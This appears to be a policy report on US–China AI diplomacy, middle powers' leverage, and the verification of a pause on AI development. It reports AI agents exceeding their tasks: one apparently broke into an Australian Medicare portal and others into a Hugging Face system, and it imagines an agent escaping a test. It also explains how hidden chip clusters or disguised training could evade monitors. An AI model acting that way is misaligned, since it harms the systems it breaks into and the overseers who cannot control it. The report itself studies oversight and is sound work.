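The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development. Since 2024 they have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, that their governments should hold talks on AI, and that each should be able to warn the other of serious AI incidents. The Trump administration also says the two countries made a broader promise about military decisions, but this does not appear in China's account.

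### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024), in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, but the governments issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the American team, under the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage particular risks. China seems to have treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had done with climate talks. Afterwards Washington said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions.

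That August, Beijing indicated that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not take place under Biden. By September 2026, the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

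In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi went further than their officials had, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Neither gave up much, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. The commitment also left them free to use AI in early-warning systems, whose output could influence a human's decision, and included no way for either to verify the other's compliance. Still, American and Chinese experts used it as a starting point in later unofficial talks, where they also compared what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*).

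### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI safety, and that the United States could hold these talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). He mainly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Five days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Its statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), didn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

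Both governments would suffer if criminals obtained a model that was good at hacking, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But a serious effort to keep such models from non-state actors would have to restrict public downloads, and Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models. This may be why Beijing did not repeat Bessent's wording.

Bessent had expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not decided who would attend or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. The first exchange took place during trade consultations in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in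 one sentence. China's Commerce Ministry later described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

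### Shenzhen and the months around it

The channel did not yet exist when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to also exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent's wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and finally to not launching a major operation without a human involved. Under the last version, an officer could approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines.

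Keeping humans "involved" is also a weaker commitment than keeping them "in control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The governments have not explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

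The dialogue's next round was due in November, and experts expected it around the Shenzhen summit. Neither the Global Times account of the leaders' meeting nor a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions a separate session, so it is unclear whether the round took place. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They will also have to deal with a tariff truce that expires on 10 January, which will leave less time for AI.

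### What each government reports

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September texts. The two texts match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording. The accounts of May and November differ much more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May: talks between the governments | Agreed (Bessent) | Agreed (Foreign Ministry) |
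| May: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Planned (Bessent) | Not in the ministry's statement |
| September: standing dialogue on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | By November | In November |
| September: channel for incidents | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: common use of the term "super intelligence" | Agreed (White House) | Text uses "AI" throughout |
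| November: humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed (Bessent) | Not mentioned |
| November: AI safety in general | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulations (Trump) | More coordination against safety risks, and AI always under human control (Xi) |

The Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI, so the two terms differ only in wording, but "SI" can still mislead. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) describes the channel as covering systems that the two governments define as superintelligence, which would be a far narrower purpose.

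The missing military agreement matters more, because an American diplomat who accused China of breaking it would have no Chinese text to cite. Xi may have accepted the agreement privately, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific promise. Chinese officials have publicly demanded human control of weapons, so Beijing probably does not object to the principle.

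### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Investigators in Beijing might trace the attack to American servers and conclude that Washington had ordered it. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A quick explanation from Washington might prevent that mistake, but only if American officials knew what had happened.

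Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The deadlines would have to be short. California's 2025 law on frontier AI generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. Chinese network operators have only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but those rules concern network security rather than the behaviour of AI models.

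Even a strict reporting duty does not help until the company knows what its systems have done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have waited a week for an explanation.

The governments would also have to agree on which incidents warrant a call. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met Triolo's test if the company had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm the channel with reports of minor break-ins, while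 a high one could leave the other government unsure what was happening during the first hours of a real crisis.

Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff to answer and understand calls, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Fakti.bg notes that the published texts do not name the institutions that will run the channel or describe its format and procedures. Even with a working channel, one side can refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

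A useful warning may reveal how capable an unreleased model is or which weakness it exploited, and the recipient could use that information for its own attacks. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But the more each government withholds, the harder it will be for the other to tell whether a reported accident was really a deliberate attack.

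### How far this is from a pause

Either government could honour all of these agreements while training ever larger models. Bessent presents this as a strength. Frudd reports that when Bessent was asked how the United States could limit military AI with China and still win the race, he called these "two very different" matters and said that "we must stay ahead".

The incident channel would be used after something had gone wrong, whereas a pause is meant to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Through the channel, Beijing would learn about an American accident but not about the training run that produced the model. MIRI's draft treaty requires countries to declare chip clusters, report training runs in advance and admit foreign inspectors, while none of the agreements so far requires either government to disclose any chips.

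Exchanging testing methods would come closest to supporting a pause, because governments that wanted to stop until certain safety conditions were met would need to agree on how to test for them. But Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices, which the two governments could do without agreeing on what should happen when a model fails a test.

### A foundation or a ceiling

Some argue that this modest cooperation can build the trust that a limit would require. Sisson told VOA that even a small agreement could lay a foundation for later ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The talks have also survived some friction, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

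If distrust is the main obstacle to a pause, a working channel between the two governments would provide evidence about whether they can trust each other. A government that promptly admitted an embarrassing accident would show that it could be honest even when honesty hurt it. That would still be weak evidence that it would stop training its best models, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a useful confidence-building measure. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow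 steps such as communication about incidents.

The record so far fits McGuire's view somewhat better. The second round of talks that Beijing announced in 2024 did not take place, the talks promised in May 2026 started about two months later than Bessent had expected, and the channel was still being set up in November. Bessent's reason for talking also makes a pause harder to reach. If Washington negotiates only while it is ahead, and Beijing fears any limit that would keep it behind, better communication will not bring them to a pause.

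But these talks have had only a few months to produce results, and neither government has publicly asked the other to limit AI development. A modest request would be for each to notify the other before its largest training runs. If both refused even that after the incident channel had worked well for a year or two, it would be hard to argue that the talks were leading towards a pause.

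## Middle powers: what they control and how they have acted

An agreement between the United States and China would affect many governments outside their talks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that these middle powers all have to regulate models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. They differ in most other ways. The Netherlands could hold up the production of advanced chips, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money and electricity but needs American permission to import the chips. Each would therefore give up something different by supporting a pause.

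### Chip-making chokepoints

Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply the lithography machines, chips and memory that AI developers need. Japanese companies make many other chip-making tools and most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print. During a pause, the four countries' governments could report every shipment to inspectors or cut off a country that broke the limits. Chips already installed would keep working, so a cut-off would take years to hurt a violator. It would be more useful for protecting a long cap than for protecting a short halt.

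So far, the four have mostly used this power to support American policy. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment in 2023. Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. ASML's best machines use a light source that the company makes in San Diego, and North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. Taiwan also relies on the United States for defence.

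Acting against China can also hurt middle powers economically. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order within two months. Either China or the United States could hurt South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China and need American permission to equip them.

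Chatham House, a British think tank, advises countries with such strengths to trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. A government that made this trade would have less reason to support a pause, because it would have given up its leverage in return for future models.

### Large markets and their rules

The European Union controls which models companies can sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. During a pause, the EU could refuse any model trained in breach of the pause's limits. The developer would lose its European customers, but that might not deter a government that wanted the model for its armed forces, and the Act exempts purely military systems.

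It is also unclear how much European rules change what developers build. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documentation for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. Italy's experience fits the first argument. Its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in spring 2023, and OpenAI returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks, not a different model. But extra documentation would not satisfy a limit on training compute, so a developer whose model exceeded the limit would have to give up either that model or the European market.

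Europeans would lose access to any model they banned. They might also face tariffs, which Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has meanwhile deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

American companies also want customers in India and Brazil, but those governments have fewer rules to use as leverage. In 2025, India chose guidelines instead of a new AI law. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. If Brazil barred an American model, it would have to expect similar retaliation.

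### Capital and electricity

The Gulf states can pay for very large data centres and supply the electricity to run them. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project led by OpenAI. It is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Gulf governments could support a pause by ending their financing of new training projects, admitting inspectors and refusing to host banned training runs. If they did not join, developers might move to the Gulf. Joining would threaten an industry that Gulf rulers hope will reduce their dependence on oil. But they need American licences for the chips, so they could hardly resist a pause that the United States supported, or impose one that it opposed.

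Chatham House argues that the UAE negotiated its partnership from a position of strength, giving up full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. It also warns that any country that makes such a deal is betting that one superpower will remain willing to provide that access.

### Expertise and diplomatic weight

Britain, Canada and France could help run a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and could help write the tests used to decide when a pause should end. The Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. France and Britain have permanent seats on the Security Council, and therefore vetoes.

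Contributing experts and hosting talks costs little money. But the British institute can examine unreleased models only if developers let it, and it might lose that access if its government supported a halt that the developers or the US government opposed.

France and Canada also have their own AI developers, Mistral and Cohere. Schwab and colleagues class both countries as middle powers because neither company appears to have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. MIRI's proposed ban would start at 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it released in 2024, so the ban could stop even a company well behind the frontier from training at its present scale.

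### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft laws published by 30 July 2026. They sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing in an area.

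| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require model developers to carry out evaluations | None |

Almost all the bodies that test AI lack the power to act on what they find. Bans on particular uses of AI are nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities. A pause would require a ban on capabilities, because it would stop developers from building a highly capable system whatever its intended use. Most middle powers would probably need new laws before they could stop a large training run in their own territory. This hardly matters while the frontier developers are in the United States and China, but it would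 if a pause there led them to look for another country.

Schwab and colleagues left out rules on defence and national security, so some governments may have powers that the study does not cover. They did not examine the Netherlands or Saudi Arabia separately, though both hold assets that a pause would need. Kenya and Nigeria are still drafting some of the strictest proposals for developers.

### Votes and summits

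Middle powers have outvoted the United States on AI when the stakes were low. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China. The panel only gathers evidence, so the vote did not commit any country to limits on AI.

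Statements at the UN show similar differences. In September 2025, South Korea presided over a Security Council debate on AI at which Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Tanner and colleagues report that at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while the American delegate talked about adoption and economic growth.

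Catastrophic risk dominated the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, but governments have moved away from the subject at later summits. In Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a much more general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Franklin (2026) expected India to continue the emphasis on growth. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed that summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary measures.

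When France hosted the G7 in June 2026, leaders discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own initiative on the most advanced AI systems.

### The June cut-off

On 12 June, three days before that summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company turned both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers, but it considered the problem minor.

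National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In late June, the government let more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it was restoring general access to Fable on 30 June.

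European politicians mostly concluded that they needed models of their own. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for AI could be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals piloting it. His colleague Tom Tugendhat saw dependence on American models as a reason for less caution, complaining that Britain had put safety ahead of opportunity and responded to AI by building "the brake".

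Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted European countries to invest together, as they had in the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build models to compete with Mythos. He preferred that Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

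European governments had wanted more independence before the order, and the Commission had presented a plan for it a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Yet at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while foreigners were still cut off, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, AI and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that many of its members wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

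The order affected access to finished models rather than training, so allies' reaction to it does not show how they would respond to a joint pause. They objected to losing access that they expected Americans to keep. A Commission spokesperson, for example, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. A limit on new training that applied to everyone would not discriminate against them.

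### The Australian portal

A week after the order, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get restricted data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.

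According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no sign that its agent reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Some headlines suggested that the agent had hacked Medicare itself.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
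| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare see the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. That day Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

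Australia therefore depended on a foreign company to tell it about an attack on its own government. The day after Albanese's announcement, the United States and China announced their bilateral channel for AI incidents, which gives Australia no right to a warning.

The Australian government set up a task force and considered making companies report such incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that the government might toughen the AI laws it had planned for 2027 because of the breach. But it still wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When Albanese described the planned laws in Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*, he spoke of protecting water supplies and electricity prices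 and choosing suitable sites for data centres. With reporting rules, Canberra would have learned of the breach sooner, but the rules would not have stopped OpenAI from training or testing the agent.

### Why they want capacity or access

Many middle powers are trying to build more computing capacity. In 2025 the EU announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Canada has set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars for domestic computing power, and India offers researchers and companies subsidised access to more than 30,000 chips. Yet middle powers might seem to have the best reasons to want a pause, since they have little chance of winning the race and would suffer from a global disaster like everyone else.

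These programmes would conflict with a strict cap. One gigafactory running 100,000 H100s could in principle reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Governments could still use the chips to run existing models, but foreign inspectors would have to monitor how the chips were used. A government that had just paid for such a facility to gain independence might not welcome the inspections.

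Like Beijing, many of these governments could fear being stuck in their current position. If training stopped now, the best models would still be American, and Washington could still withdraw access to them. A minister can point to the benefits of an access contract or a national data centre before the next election. A pause would reduce risk in a way voters could not see, and only if the United States and China both joined.

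A government can believe that AI is seriously dangerous and still decide that its own support for a pause would change nothing and would anger the country that supplies its models. Franklin argues that the rift between Europe and the Trump administration gives middle powers more room to press both the United States and China on safety, because Beijing has less reason to see them as American proxies. This is plausible, but many middle powers still want Washington's favour, as the rush to join Pax Silica shows.

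### Politicians and public opinion

Some politicians have asked for much stricter limits than their governments support. In December 2025, more than 100 British members of parliament and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though such rules need not include a pause. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, went further in autumn 2025 by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Former leaders do not have to negotiate with Washington after taking such positions.

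Public concern about AI varies widely between countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was about half in Italy, Australia and Brazil but 16% in South Korea. A campaign for a pause would therefore start with much less public concern in South Korea, one of the countries that make the essential memory chips.

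Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, so people elsewhere might not see a pause run only by Washington and Beijing as legitimate. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. But people who want regulation may be thinking of fraud or privacy, and neither result shows how many would accept a halt to development.

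National polls come closer to that question. In a British YouGov poll published in early 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 60% supported a ban on developing AI "smarter than humans". In an August 2026 survey cited by The Straits Times, a month before Australians learned about the Medicare portal, 44% of them saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

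## Whether compliance could be verified

To check a pause agreement, inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what those chips are doing, and what AI researchers are working on. Satellites can already help locate chips if they are in a large data centre. Engineers have built prototypes for checking what chips are doing, but have tested them mostly on single chips. Finding out what researchers are working on depends largely on people telling the truth. No treaty applies any of these methods to AI yet.

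| Method | What it would check | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Where chips are | Companies keep them; an international register is only proposed |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where chips are | In use for large sites |
| Visits by foreign inspectors | Where chips are and what they do | Only proposed for AI |
| Sensors on a chip's power supply | What chips do | Prototyped |
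| Recomputing samples of declared work | What chips do | Prototyped |
| Network taps | What chips do | Prototyped |
| Reports from the chips themselves | What chips do | Some security features on sale; use by inspectors only proposed |
| Slow connections between chips | What chips do | Only proposed |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Research and hidden chips | In use in other fields; only proposed for an AI treaty |

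### How many hidden chips matter

An H100 chip training a model performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed in the 16-bit number format common in training. A cluster of N chips therefore needs 10^24 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds to reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues judged how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes.

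| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit, assuming a faster 8-bit format and higher efficiency. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would take little more than a day. With or without those assumptions, 16 hidden chips pose little immediate danger, while 10,000 could finish a banned run before anyone had organised an inspection. Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the difficult case, because they could reach the limit in a month and nobody is sure that inspectors could find them.

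### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each country would first send the treaty's technical body a register listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would compare the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, then visit sites to count the chips. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips in advance. It would also certify the destruction of broken chips, so that owners could not report working ones as scrap. Countries would update the register every 90 days. In that time, 10,000 chips could complete about 30 training runs at the limit, so the register would be of little use without continuous monitoring.

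New chips are easier to track than old ones because few plants make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips there and track them through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Inspectors would also have to monitor China's own chipmakers, and the draft would halt production at any plant they could not monitor.

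Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports what Epoch AI found using public sources. Epoch AI located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A cluster in one place containing 1% of those 4.5 million chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours if the chips were as fast as H100s. Governments should be able to trace more chips than Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and could not demand records. But official sales records would not show where smuggled chips had ended up.

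Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but the method can fail for smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Electricity use is another clue. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a large site needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Some factories need similar lines, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to confirm that it is one.

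If intelligence pointed to a hidden site and the Executive Council approved a search, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such searches a year. That might be enough to investigate a few suspicious industrial buildings, but not to look for clusters of 50 chips in ordinary offices.

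The draft treaty's timetable reflects this difficulty. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Under the treaty text, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but according to an appendix, finding the smallest clusters could take up to two years. A cluster of 90 chips could complete two banned runs in those two years.

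Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Most of the measures in the proposals concern chips that inspectors already know about, and fewer concern hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs come to need less hardware.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

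Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, so a government that wanted to cheat would need fewer chips every year. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train a matching model in six months if this progress continues. For a model that needs C operations today, the number of H100s needed after t years is C / (6.3 × 10^21 × 3^t), because one H100 performs about 6.3 × 10^21 useful operations in six months.

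| Training compute the model needs today (FLOP) | Chips needed now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the draft's limit) | 160 | 18 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 180 | 20 |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 5 × 10^26 (the estimate for Grok 4) | 79,000 | 8,800 | 980 |

Today, a secret attempt to match Grok 4 would need about eight times as many chips as the smallest site that satellites reliably detect would hold. Two years from now, it would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Matching a model at the draft's limit would then take 18 chips, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 without inspection.

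A low limit is much harder to check than a high one, but exceeding a low limit slightly would matter less at first, because many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already free to download. A government that cheated to get ahead would have to surpass the best existing models, which for now takes a very large data center. Better algorithms would gradually make this possible at smaller sites, which are harder to detect.

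Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2 alone, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such invention could undermine an agreement with little warning. They would therefore ban research on better training methods and on more efficient chips, since a cluster that needs less electricity is easier to hide. If the research ban worked, the numbers in the table would stay close to its second column.

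### What the chips are doing

The draft allows data centres to keep running existing models (inference) but not to train large new ones. Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to distinguish inference from training.

Chips could report on their own work in great detail. But Gargiulo and Kulp explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that the operator controls the software that reads a chip's internal sensors, and could invent the readings or replay old ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips able to resist tampering by a competent state.

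Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped an external sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. In training, a chip repeatedly processes some data, works out the model's errors and updates the model. The update causes a short, distinctive dip in the current that does not occur during inference. The researchers recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, five seconds at a time, and built software to classify the recordings. It sorted training, inference and other work correctly 97% of the time on language models that were not used to build it.

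Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Even without examples of the disguise being tested, the software recognised at least 99% of the training for three of them. For the fourth, it recognised between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%, but they added the rule specifically for this disguise, so the result is little evidence of how well the software would detect training under a new one.

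The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the largest slowdown, 10,000 chips would need more than nine days instead of three to reach the draft's limit. That would give inspectors more time but would not stop a government willing to wait.

Because inspectors cannot foresee every way of disguising prohibited work, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discussed recording what permitted work looks like and treating anything else as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 chip with a very small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

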